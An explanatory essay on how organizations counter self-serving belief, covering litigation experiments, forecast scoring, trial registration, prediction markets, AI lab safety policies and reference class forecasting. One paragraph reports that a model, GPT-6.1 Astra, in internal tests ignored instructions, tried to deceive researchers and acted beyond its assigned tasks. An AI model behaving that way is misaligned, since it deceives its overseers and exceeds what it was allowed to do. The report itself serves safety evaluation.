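# Organizational practices against interest-driven belief, and how well they work

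## How an organization's interests shape what its members believe

An interest-driven belief is a sincere belief that has shifted toward what benefits the person who holds it or their organization. For example, a product manager who has spent two years on a launch comes to think the market is ready, and surgeons think well of the operation that funds their department. They may be right, but they would probably have read the same facts differently in another position.

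Organizations use several practices to keep their interests from distorting what their members believe. Staff write down forecasts before the results are in, base estimates on how similar projects turned out, or search their own plans for faults. Managers appoint critics and protect people who disagree. Some organizations go further and bring in outside reviewers, hand questions to independent bodies, or keep people with a stake in a decision from taking part in it. The problem is pressing at AI companies, because a company that has spent heavily on training a model also does much of the work of judging whether the model is safe enough to release. How well the practices work depends a good deal on the kind of error they are meant to prevent.

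An interest-driven belief differs from a lie because the person sincerely holds it. The threat of an audit can make a liar report what they really believe, but someone with an interest-driven belief is already doing so. Interest-driven beliefs also differ from the many mistakes that favor nobody, such as trusting small samples too much whether the results help or hurt one's project. A statistics course may help with that kind of mistake, but it may do little for someone who knows statistics well and applies them more strictly to bad news than to good.

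These are hard to tell apart inside a real company, because nobody can observe what the product manager would have believed if employed by a competitor. Experimenters can come close by randomly assigning people different interests.

### The litigation experiments

George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues did this in the 1990s with a lawsuit, whose set-up Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe. A motorcycle and a car have collided, and the plaintiff wants $100,000 from the defendant. Two students take the parts, which the experimenters hand out at random. Both read the same 27 pages of background, testimony and witness reports. Both know that the other has the same pages and that a judge has already ruled on them. Each then guesses what the judge awarded, and earns money or course credit if the guess comes close. After that they have half an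 hour to settle. Every five minutes without a deal costs each of them $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agree, the judge's figure applies. (It was $30,560.)

Over the series of experiments, plaintiffs' guesses averaged almost twice defendants'. This gap is a self-serving bias, in which people on opposite sides judge the same evidence in their own favor. In the 1997 experiment, the guesses of the 10 pairs who failed to settle had differed by $41,800 on average, compared with $6,562 for the 39 pairs who settled. Failing to settle cost each side $30,000 in the game's money, about as much as the award in dispute.

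The gap between the two groups' predictions can be attributed to the students' assigned roles. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in every trait they had beforehand, including temperament, politics and sympathy for motorcyclists. Both groups read the same file, so neither simply knew more. A mistake that favors neither side, such as a general habit of overestimating what judges award, would push both groups' guesses the same way and leave no gap. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, adds that the true probability of an outcome has only one value, so if two groups' predictions differ systematically, at least one group must be wrong. Working lawyers' predictions also lean toward their clients, but this is weaker evidence that the role causes the bias, because lawyers have some choice over whom they represent, and those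 who already favor a side may choose to represent it.

The failure of the rewards is the more surprising result. A reward for accuracy works when people are holding back a better answer, but these students didn't have one. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. On that account, people become biased as they read, because testimony that helps their side seems solid to them and testimony that hurts it seems confused. By the time they guess, their honest best estimate is already off, and the reward pays them to report that estimate.

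The bias may persist even when the rewards for accuracy are larger. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where they are randomly assigned a side of each motion. The debaters came to believe factual claims that suited their side, even when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. An earlier version of the study, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), also found that debaters were more willing to donate to charities aligned with their assigned side, which suggests that they weren't just pretending to hold these beliefs.

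The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Schwardmann and colleagues found smaller effects among debaters than laboratory studies had. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, reran a 1995 version of the lawsuit in which some students learned their role before reading the file and others afterwards. Knowing the role first again made settlement less frequent, and the students' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for all of that drop. But the drop was much smaller than in the original, so small that a Bayesian analysis favored a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success. The slant seems real in several settings, but "almost twice" is a poor guide to its usual size.

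Motive may not fully explain why people come to believe in their own side. Spamann gave 391 law students parts in a mock Supreme Court argument and afterwards asked them who would win. In most sessions, they had held their parts for about 40 minutes or less. Half of those who had argued for the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with a fifth of those who had argued for the respondent and 40% of those who had played a justice. The argument was over by then, and nobody had anything left to gain from believing in their side. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias", and thinks the pattern fits better with people settling on whichever story becomes coherent as they build it. If Spamann is right, taking away a manager's bonus would not undo the bias left by months of arguing for a project. Spamann also points out that a gap of 30 percentage points is compatible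 with seven students in ten having no bias at all.

### What organizations add

The students had no colleagues or boss, and their careers did not depend on the accident. People in real organizations face all three influences. Because the experimenters left them out, estimates of their effect rest more on inference than on measurement.

The plaintiff faced a defendant whose errors ran the other way, but nearly everyone inside a company shares the same interest. Their errors therefore do not cancel when they pool their opinions, and agreement among colleagues feels like confirmation when it may only reflect that shared interest. Because the company has no opposing side whose beliefs can be compared with its own, anyone who wants to know how slanted the staff are has to use outsiders' estimates or the record of past forecasts.

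The experimenters gave everyone the same 27-page file, but in an organization, the people who write the file have a stake in the conclusion. If an engineer leaves a doubtful result out of a summary and a manager then shortens that summary for the executives, even an unbiased executive would reach a slanted conclusion.

People have much more at stake in their careers than a better mark in a negotiation class. They also aren't randomly assigned to their employers. People who believe in a product apply for jobs at the company that makes it, and people who lose faith in it leave. This sorting makes it harder for researchers to separate cause from effect, and it further slants what the organization's members believe. Professional standards do not seem to prevent such bias. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions in civil lawsuits, reports that psychological experts who believed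 the prosecution had hired them gave criminal defendants higher risk scores than experts who believed they were working for the defense, on the same facts.

Experience mostly fails to correct interest-driven beliefs, and Babcock and colleagues explain why. To learn from experience, a litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly, do worse than expected, and then blame their own judgment instead of the judge. Most organizations get far fewer chances than that to test their beliefs. A strategy takes years to play out, and people can blame disappointing results on a recession or a new competitor. Rare disasters are even harder to learn from, since a quiet year can result from either sound precautions or luck.

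The closest thing to a test in real organizations is a survey of school districts in Pennsylvania. According to Scientific American, Loewenstein and Babcock wrote to school-board presidents and the heads of teachers' unions to see whether the bias appeared outside the laboratory. They found it in what each side considered fair, and the bias was related to impasses in pay negotiations. However, the respondents had not been randomly assigned to their posts, and some may have answered with the next round of bargaining in mind. The survey supports the laboratory work but doesn't show how much of the bias the organizations themselves produced.

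### Three kinds of remedy

Debiasing, in the broad sense, is any procedure meant to reduce a systematic error in judgment. Such procedures differ in what they change:

- **The reasoner.** Training, warnings, or an instruction to think about how one might be wrong.
- **The procedure.** Recording forecasts before a test begins, for example, or giving someone the job of arguing against the plan.
- **Who judges.** Bringing in a reviewer from outside, or sending the interested person out of the room.

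Telling people about the bias is the easiest remedy, but it seems to achieve very little. In earlier work by Babcock and colleagues, litigants who had heard about the bias expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. Neither the gap between the two sides nor the settlement rate changed. Spamann reminded some of the law students that they should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 without, but the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was just noise. More demanding exercises, such as having litigants list the weaknesses of their own case, can do better.

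In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024) reviewed 100 experiments from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022. Thirty-two tested training, warnings or feedback, the only methods the researchers call "debiasing". Sixty-two tested choice architecture, which means changing how options or information reach the decision-maker, such as by making the better option the default. Six combined the two approaches.

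Both approaches had some success against every category of error in the review. But no experiment compared the two approaches, so a manager cannot learn from them which to try first. Only two experiments dealt with group decisions. Of the 32 experiments on training, warnings and feedback, 23 took place in a laboratory and 5 in the field.

The review is less informative about interest-driven belief than its size suggests. The experiments targeted more than 40 errors, many of which can occur without any interest in the outcome, such as neglecting base rates, anchoring on an irrelevant number, and ignoring sample size. "Motivated reasoning" is a single entry in the list. Fasolo and colleagues also left out accountability, the requirement to justify one's decisions to others, because it reduces some biases and worsens others. Their two main categories don't cover changing who makes the judgment.

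Choice architecture is also difficult here because it needs someone who already knows which option is less biased and can arrange the decision to favor it. In a company whose leaders share the interest behind the bias, that person is probably biased too.

Much of the evidence for practices against interest-driven belief therefore comes from research on errors without a motive. It may still apply to motivated errors, since listing the weaknesses in their own case helped the litigants, who did have a motive. But a prompt that helps someone who has overlooked a consideration could fail with someone who has noticed it and has reasons to dismiss it.

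### Four levels of effect

Researchers who study these practices measure very different things, and "it worked" can mean anything from a longer meeting to a disaster averted. The useful question is how far a practice reached. Suppose an AI company is preparing to release a model and appoints a critic to attack the case for release. The critic's work could have an effect at any of four levels:

1. **More considerations raised.** The critic points out two kinds of misuse that the release memo had left out.
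2. **Less slanted or more accurate judgment.** Staff who had put the chance of serious misuse at 1% move to 4%, closer to the figure that well-informed people with no stake in the release would give.
3. **A different decision.** The company holds the model back for a month to strengthen its safeguards.
4. **Better results.** Fewer people come to harm than would have under the original plan.

A practice that has an effect at one level may not have one at the next. A memo can grow by ten pages without changing anyone's estimate, and staff can revise their estimates but still release the model on the planned day. A practice can also change a decision without changing a belief. If the company has committed in advance to delay release whenever a certain test fails, it will delay even if everyone still thinks the model is safe.

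Better results are the hardest to establish, because a bad decision can turn out well by luck and nobody can observe how a release that didn't happen would have gone. The litigation experiments are unusual because Babcock and colleagues could record each student's guess, whether the pair settled and what the dispute cost them, all on a case where the judge's answer was already known. An organization that adopts one of these practices usually has only the minutes of the meeting as evidence, and these may show that somebody raised an objection but seldom that it made any difference.

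## Writing down forecasts and decision rules before the results are in

A written forecast is better evidence than minutes because anyone can compare it with what later happened. A pre-registered forecast is a dated prediction with a probability and a rule for judging whether it came true. The forecaster records it before the outcome is known, in a place where nobody can alter it. It often comes with a decision rule, which sets out in advance what the organization will do if a given result appears. A collection of forecasts helps an organization measure how far its beliefs lean toward its interests. A decision rule can limit the harm from those beliefs even if nobody changes their mind.

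Forecasts and decision rules both have to be written down before the results are in. The students in the litigation experiments became biased as they read the file, and people can become biased in the same way as they read test results. If nobody has said beforehand what a bad result would look like, they can come to see a failed test as badly designed and a passed test as sound.

### How to write one

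Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in June and relies on a new filter to stop people from using it to build weapons. The release team would write down, in this order:

1. The claim, worded so that it could turn out false. "The filter is robust" is too loose. "Outside testers will not get past the filter in 200 hours of trying" is better.
2. The settling rule. The team might count the filter as beaten if the testers get usable answers to 5 of 20 questions chosen beforehand. It should also cover awkward cases, such as testers who manage only 150 hours.
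3. The probability. Each person writes down a number alone, before any discussion, so that junior staff don't copy their boss.
4. The date of the forecast and the date on which someone will settle it.
5. The name of the person who will settle it, preferably someone who gains nothing from an early release.
6. The decision rule. If the testers get through, the company postpones the release by at least four weeks and repeats the test on the repaired filter.

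The team then sends the record to someone outside the team for safekeeping, and only after that do the testers start.

The rule for settling a forecast usually takes the most work to write. Drawing on Google's experience with thousands of forecasters, Schwarz and Taylor (2021, *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*) advise companies to appoint people to review each question's wording, data source and time frame. They also suggest starting with questions about the next quarter instead of the next year, because forecasters improve when they find out how they did.

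### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe, so the score gives them no reason to exaggerate.

Suppose a team gives each of ten safeguards a 90% chance of being ready on time, and six are. Each of the six adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the team's total, and each of the four late ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Dividing the total of 3.30 by ten gives a score of 0.33. A colleague who said 60% for each safeguard would have scored 0.24.

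The Brier score does not show which way the team was wrong. A pessimist who gave each safeguard a 30% chance would also have scored 0.33. The signed error, which is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, does show the direction. For the team, it is 0.90 − 0.60 = +0.30.

| Forecast for each safeguard | Brier score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | +0.30 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.00 |
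| 30% | 0.33 | −0.30 |

When a forecaster gives every event the same probability, the slant adds the square of the signed error to the score. Here it adds 0.09, the whole difference between 0.33 and 0.24.

The signed error works only if "yes" always means the outcome the organization wants. If half the questions ask whether a safeguard will be ready and half ask whether it will be late, an optimist's errors cancel out.

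Ten forecasts are also very few. If each safeguard really had a 90% chance of being ready and the ten were independent, six or fewer would be ready only about once in eighty tries. But one contractor's delay could have held up all four late safeguards, in which case the team made one mistake rather than four. Even a long record of positive errors doesn't prove that the team's interests caused them, because people also underestimate how long things take when they have little at stake. Forecasts on the same questions from people outside the project would help to distinguish these two causes.

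### Registering medical trials

A trial of a heart drug may measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure and other outcomes. Investigators who have seen the results can sincerely come to think that the measure that improved was the important one all along. Registration makes this harder by requiring them to name their primary outcome in advance.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered before publication, and 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 trials published from 2000 onward had been registered before publication, and only 2 found such a benefit. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure.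 If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they might have reported almost half of the later trials as successes.

Commercial interests were still present, since industry had given money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials were a harder test because they compared new drugs with existing treatments instead of a placebo, but the share that used a placebo had hardly changed.

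Still, this is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed besides registration. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. Some of those trials began in the early 1990s, and investigators may have registered them years after they started. Two successes in 25 also looks low for trials of this kind. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covered 120 very large trials, of which 33 (28%) significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for some of the drop that Kaplan and Irvin found, but their data cannot show how much. The drop is in what investigators reported, which is the second level of effect, and Kaplan and Irvin did not study whether doctors prescribed differently as a result.

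Registration also depends on someone comparing the finished paper with the plan. If nobody does, the investigators can quietly swap one outcome for another, and readers will trust the paper more than they should because it had a plan. Some journals therefore publish Registered Reports. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect data, and the editor agrees to publish the results whatever they are. The researchers then have less need of a positive result, and the reviewers know what the researchers promised to do. A company's board could similarly approve a test plan and agree beforehand to accept either answer.

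### Prediction markets inside companies

In an internal prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, such as a product launching on time. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 70 cents, the traders together put the chance of the event at roughly 70%.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and a basic-materials company. Google let all its employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, with about $10,000 in prizes each quarter. Ford invited staff from marketing, engineering and design to forecast weekly car sales and to predict which new features focus groups would like. The third company had 57 hand-picked employees bet mostly on outside events, such as changes in commodity prices.

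The market prices were more accurate than the experts' forecasts at all three companies. At Ford, the squared error was about a quarter lower than that of the company's own sales forecasters, although the comparison covered only 13 weeks and the difference could be chance. The improvement was about as large at Google, where the comparison was with ranges that product managers had set, and 8–9% at the third company. (Cowgill had helped to create Google's markets as an employee, so he had some stake in how they looked.)

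Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about their own work. They overpriced on-time project completion by about 24 percentage points, after an adjustment for how far the price was from even odds. They showed no clear optimism about demand or product quality, and they were somewhat pessimistic about outside news. People working on a project, and their friends, placed more of the optimistic bets.

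Some of the optimistic traders may have been trying to impress their managers. But prices for good outcomes also ran 3 to 4 points higher after Google's shares had risen by 2%, and the effect soon faded, which looks more like mood than calculation. The optimism had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data, as experienced traders bet against it. Unlike simply pooling opinions, a market rewards colleagues with less at stake for disagreeing.

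The evidence from the other two companies is weaker. Ford's traders overrated features that had only lukewarm support among staff, but an optimistic bet there always meant buying, so the researchers could not separate optimism from a general preference for buying. The third company's traders, who bet on things they couldn't control, showed almost no optimism bias. The published version of the study, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), mentions the bias only at Google.

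Managers sometimes acted on the prices. A senior Google executive told a company-wide meeting that the company had failed for six quarters to fill an important post, and that the traders had predicted this. Google changed its plans for the new team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter. Ford said it had decided against an in-car vacuum and a bike carrier partly because of trading in its market.

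But Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior managers had a market closed or restricted after it pointed to trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. The researchers had hoped to test whether having a market improved results by choosing at random which Google goals got one, but there were too few goals to detect a plausible effect.

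*Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) reports that Google's first prediction market ran from 2005 to 2007 and ended after its main advocates left the company. A second one began in 2020, and by December 2021 more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the employees consulted saw no evidence that executives paid it much attention when making decisions. Its most popular use seemed to be predicting when everyone would have to return to the office.

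Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, attributed the lack of interest in the earlier market partly to securities law. Managers most wanted answers to sensitive questions, such as whether an acquisition would go through, and anyone who saw the price on such a question would become an insider.

Yagudin and colleagues, three forecasters advising a lending company, found that many large companies have tried prediction markets and most dropped them after a trial. They recommended that the lender not set one up, partly because good questions are hard to write and the markets can upset people. They also note that an accurate forecast is of very little use if it changes no decision.

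### Decision rules at AI labs

A safety framework is an AI lab's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of capability. It works like a set of decision rules. Anthropic (2023) published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The company said it would stop developing and releasing a model, at least temporarily, if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the model reached the next capability level.

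The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company turned on stricter protections against misuse and theft because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had written the policy expecting that it would be clear when a model crossed the threshold, but it spent a long period unsure whether one had.

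On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund give the company's two main reasons. If Anthropic paused while its competitors carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger enormous costs. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises regular reports arguing how large the risks from its models are and why, and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Some of the old requirements are now recommendations for the whole industry.

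Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding. It had always contained an escape clause, which the company widened in the second version to cover cases where competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a report admitting to such risks would cause far less alarm than a pause. They add that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. On balance, though, they came to view the change fairly favorably, because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have kept.

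If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic was always unlikely to pause, then its voluntary decision rule could shape its behavior only as long as the company preferred following the rule to the embarrassment of repealing it.

Anthropic's point about incentives is serious. When crossing a line has severe consequences, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a strong incentive to believe that it hasn't, much as governments bound by budget rules tend to make overly optimistic growth forecasts. Anthropic responded by making the consequences milder, but it could instead have kept them and had someone else judge whether the model had crossed the line.

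The threshold for AI research shows how hard such changes are to interpret from outside. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments, which included a staff survey, were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

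On April 2 Anthropic also reworded that threshold. Readers had pointed out that it could mean doubling either the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and the company said it meant the first. If AI doubled researchers' productivity but the company had no more computing power for experiments, overall progress might speed up by much less than twofold. Anthropic said the rewording did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the threshold was now higher than it had seemed to anyone who had read it the second way.

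The changes may have been honest repairs to a badly written rule, or Anthropic may have found fault with the rule because a model was about to reach it. The timing fits both explanations, but outsiders can at least ask which is right because Anthropic keeps a public log of every version.

OpenAI made a costlier decision that September, when it confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model fell short of its safety standard (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

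This reached the third level of effect, a different decision, and that decision went against the company's commercial interest. It is much less clear that OpenAI was following a rule. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests a standard, but an outsider can't tell from it whether the company set a passing score before the tests or decided after seeing the results that they were bad enough.

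That matters less for this model than for the ones OpenAI does release, because holding back a product shows that a company can decide against a release. When a company does release a product, outsiders need to know what score would have stopped the release.

### Scoring Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. A company that raises money on the promise of rapid progress has an interest in believing such a forecast, so it is a good one to score against what happens.

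Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 lacked several of the parts that a pre-registered forecast needs. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in autumn 2025, was an attempt to supply them. It assumed a probability of about 50%, because Anthropic had given no number and its statements ranged from "we expect" to "could". It proposed counting the forecast as clearly wrong if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of three things: run AI research with virtually no human help, do the remote work of most scientific research, or do the great majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Its own estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 was about 6%.

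If Anthropic meant 50%, it will score 0.25 whatever happens. The Redwood author, who gave 6%, will score about 0.004 if powerful AI does not arrive in time and 0.88 if it does. The 6% dates from autumn 2025, and AI has advanced quickly since, so it is not a current estimate. It is still fair to score, because the author wrote it down before the outcome was known.

One result would be weak evidence of how well either side forecasts, so the Redwood author wanted Anthropic to predict earlier milestones on which the two sides would disagree. The one candidate was a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025. The author thought this had not come true by then, but called the situation "somewhat complicated". The answer depends partly on whose code counts, and on whether scripts run once and thrown away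 count as much as code that goes into a product.

### How the practice fails

Vague terms are the most common problem, and forecasters rarely notice them because they know what they meant. Anthropic's description of powerful AI included both proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, so two fair-minded judges could disagree about whether a system that proved theorems brilliantly but wrote bad novels met the description. Forecasters can easily test their wording by inventing four or five possible outcomes, including some awkward ones, and asking two people from outside the project to judge independently whether the forecast came true in each. If the two disagree, the wording needs more work.

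A clear rule can still change when it becomes inconvenient. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tests, and left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, which may well be true. Its remedies included doubling the interval between tests to six months and making the policy more flexible.

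An organization needs to be able to fix a bad rule. The fix is more credible if it applies only from the next model or project onward, and if someone judges the current case under both the old and new wording and publishes both results. A company can then say it thinks its old threshold was badly designed while still admitting that the model crossed it.

When forecasts aren't tied to a decision, their failure is harder to notice, as Google's second market suggests. Before collecting forecasts, whoever runs the exercise should ask the person in charge what they would do if the forecast were 30%, and what they would do if it were 70%. If they would do the same thing either way, the forecasts won't affect this decision, though they may still help measure how optimistic the staff are. If the answers differ, the person has already stated most of a decision rule and only needs to write it down.

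## Estimating from the record of similar cases

Most people make a forecast by working through the plan, listing the tasks, guessing how long each will take and adding a little for trouble. The outside view is instead an estimate based on how similar cases turned out. It helps counter interest-driven belief because the length of past projects doesn't depend on what anyone hopes for the present one.

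Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who joined a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members each wrote down how long the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and the curriculum was rarely used.

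The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't used that knowledge. Kahneman and Tversky argue in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that people typically rely on the details of the case in front of them, even when those details are scanty, and neglect how similar cases usually end. They call the resulting tendency to underestimate time and cost the planning fallacy.

Part of the problem is that small risks add up. If a project will be late when any one of ten things goes wrong, and each has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the project has only about a 60% chance of finishing on time. Planners who consider the risks one by one notice only that each is small. When they add slack, they rarely add enough, because they start from the plan and adjust too little. The planning fallacy often appears even when planners are penalized for underestimating.

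Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters start from the average of similar cases and move toward an expert's estimate, based on the details of the case, only as far as such estimates have proved informative. If a publisher's impressions of manuscripts have been unrelated to sales, the publisher should predict average sales for every book, including one that reads like a best-seller. They presented the procedure as a suggestion because nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

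### Making a reference class forecast

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large construction projects, turned the idea into a routine called reference class forecasting. A reference class is the set of similar past cases from which the forecaster takes the outside view. The forecaster works through five steps:

1. Choose the class. It should be broad enough to give a usable number of cases and narrow enough that they resemble the present one.
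2. Collect the planned and actual figures for each case, and divide actual by planned. The old plans should come from the same stage as the present plan.
3. Rank the ratios from lowest to highest, which gives the distribution of overruns.
4. Choose an acceptable chance of overrun.
5. Find the ratio that matches that chance and multiply the present plan by it. The amount this adds is the uplift.

Suppose an AI company plans to build a safeguard in 10 weeks. Its twelve finished safeguard projects took 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 times as long as planned. Only three finished on time. The median ratio is 1.35, so the company has about an even chance of finishing within 13.5 weeks. If it will accept no more than a one-in-five chance of being late, it needs to allow 20 weeks, because ten of the twelve projects (83%) took at most 2.0 times as long as planned, while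 only nine (75%) took at most 1.7 times as long.

The right level of caution depends on what the company will do with the date. Transport Infrastructure Ireland's *Reference Class Forecasting*, a set of guidelines for national roads, explains that managers who oversee many projects often use the 50% figure, since some projects will run over and others under. Managers who need a single budget to hold often use the 80% figure. A company that can't release a model without the safeguard similarly needs its date to hold, so it should plan on 20 weeks.

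Twelve cases are too few for a precise answer. Even if they are independent draws from a single stable population, a 96% confidence interval for the true median runs from the third case to the tenth, or from 10 weeks to 20. In *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, Oxford Global Projects (2020) says that a proper forecast needs at least 20 cases, but that any data are better than none.

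The list also leaves out projects that nobody finished. Suppose the company had abandoned three other safeguards. If it ranks them as later than all the finished ones, the median of the fifteen rises to 1.5 and the 80% figure to 3.0, so the cautious date moves from 20 weeks to 30. In Kahneman's story, a reference class of only finished curricula would have hidden the 40% chance of never finishing.

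### Better forecasts, smaller overruns and better decisions

Most of the evidence comes from construction. Flyvbjerg reports average cost overruns of 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. Random mistakes would have left about as many projects under budget as over it.

In 2003 the British Treasury told officials to correct for optimism with data from past projects, and the Department for Transport adopted reference class forecasting the next year. The department later hired Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy to which Flyvbjerg belongs, to update its figures. These are the international uplifts for projects at the full business case, the last of three approval stages:

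| Type of project | Past cases | Uplift for 50% certainty | Uplift for 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 50% |

A forecaster needs the whole distribution of overruns, as the IT figures show. The median project met its budget, but one in five overran by more than half, and the average overrun was 42%. A manager who remembers a typical IT project would see no need for an uplift. The uplift can also depend on the stage of the plan. For rail projects at the first outline stage, the 80% uplift is 121%, twice the figure in the table, while the 50% uplift is the same.

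Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, examined whether the British policy worked. Among 39 large transport projects approved after 2003, the average cost overrun was 5%. An earlier study for the Treasury had found 38% among 50 large public projects from the previous two decades.

The drop is large, but it doesn't mean that projects became cheaper, because Park measured overruns against budgets that already included an allowance for risk. Suppose planners price a road at £100 million and it ends up costing £138 million. Adding £31 million to the budget at the start cuts the overrun from 38% to 5%, but taxpayers still pay £138 million. The allowance is still useful because it gives the government a more realistic estimate before it decides. Park did not study whether ministers then chose different projects.

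Park also compared the British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had used computer simulations of cost risks instead. The British budgets were meant to give each project a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects stayed within budget. The American budgets were meant to give a 70% chance, but only 53% of the projects stayed within budget. This comparison is better evidence than the before-and-after one because both countries' budgets included contingency money, though the countries differ in much besides forecasting. The costs of individual British projects remained hard to predict, ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over, and the British results varied more than the American ones.

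A budget can also become more cautious without becoming more accurate. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, studied an Australian state road authority that used past performance to set ranges for contingency money and checked new estimates against old projects. Its projects came in 9.7% under budget on average, while a sample of conventionally estimated construction projects averaged 3.9% over. The road authority's average error was more than twice as large and its results varied at least as much, although Liu and colleagues call its approach more accurate. Budgeting too much for one road also leaves less money for other projects in the meantime.

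Direct tests of forecasts are more encouraging. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used data from real projects to compare the method with simulations and with earned value management, which projects the final cost and date from progress so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025). Oxford Global Projects describes a Turkish study of 420 public buildings in which researchers derived uplifts from three-quarters of the buildings and tested them on the rest. The uplifts improved the forecasts, most clearly at the early stages, when planners had few details.

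Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on the method and found generally positive but mixed results. Many of the favorable studies cover few projects. A case study of a Danish project costing billions of kroner found no gain in accuracy. One earlier review found no experimental, statistically validated research on the method outside engineering. The closest thing to a test on other subjects may be a study of 399 political forecasters, which Oxford Global Projects also describes. Training in probabilistic reasoning made them more accurate, and the part about comparison classes and base rates contributed most.

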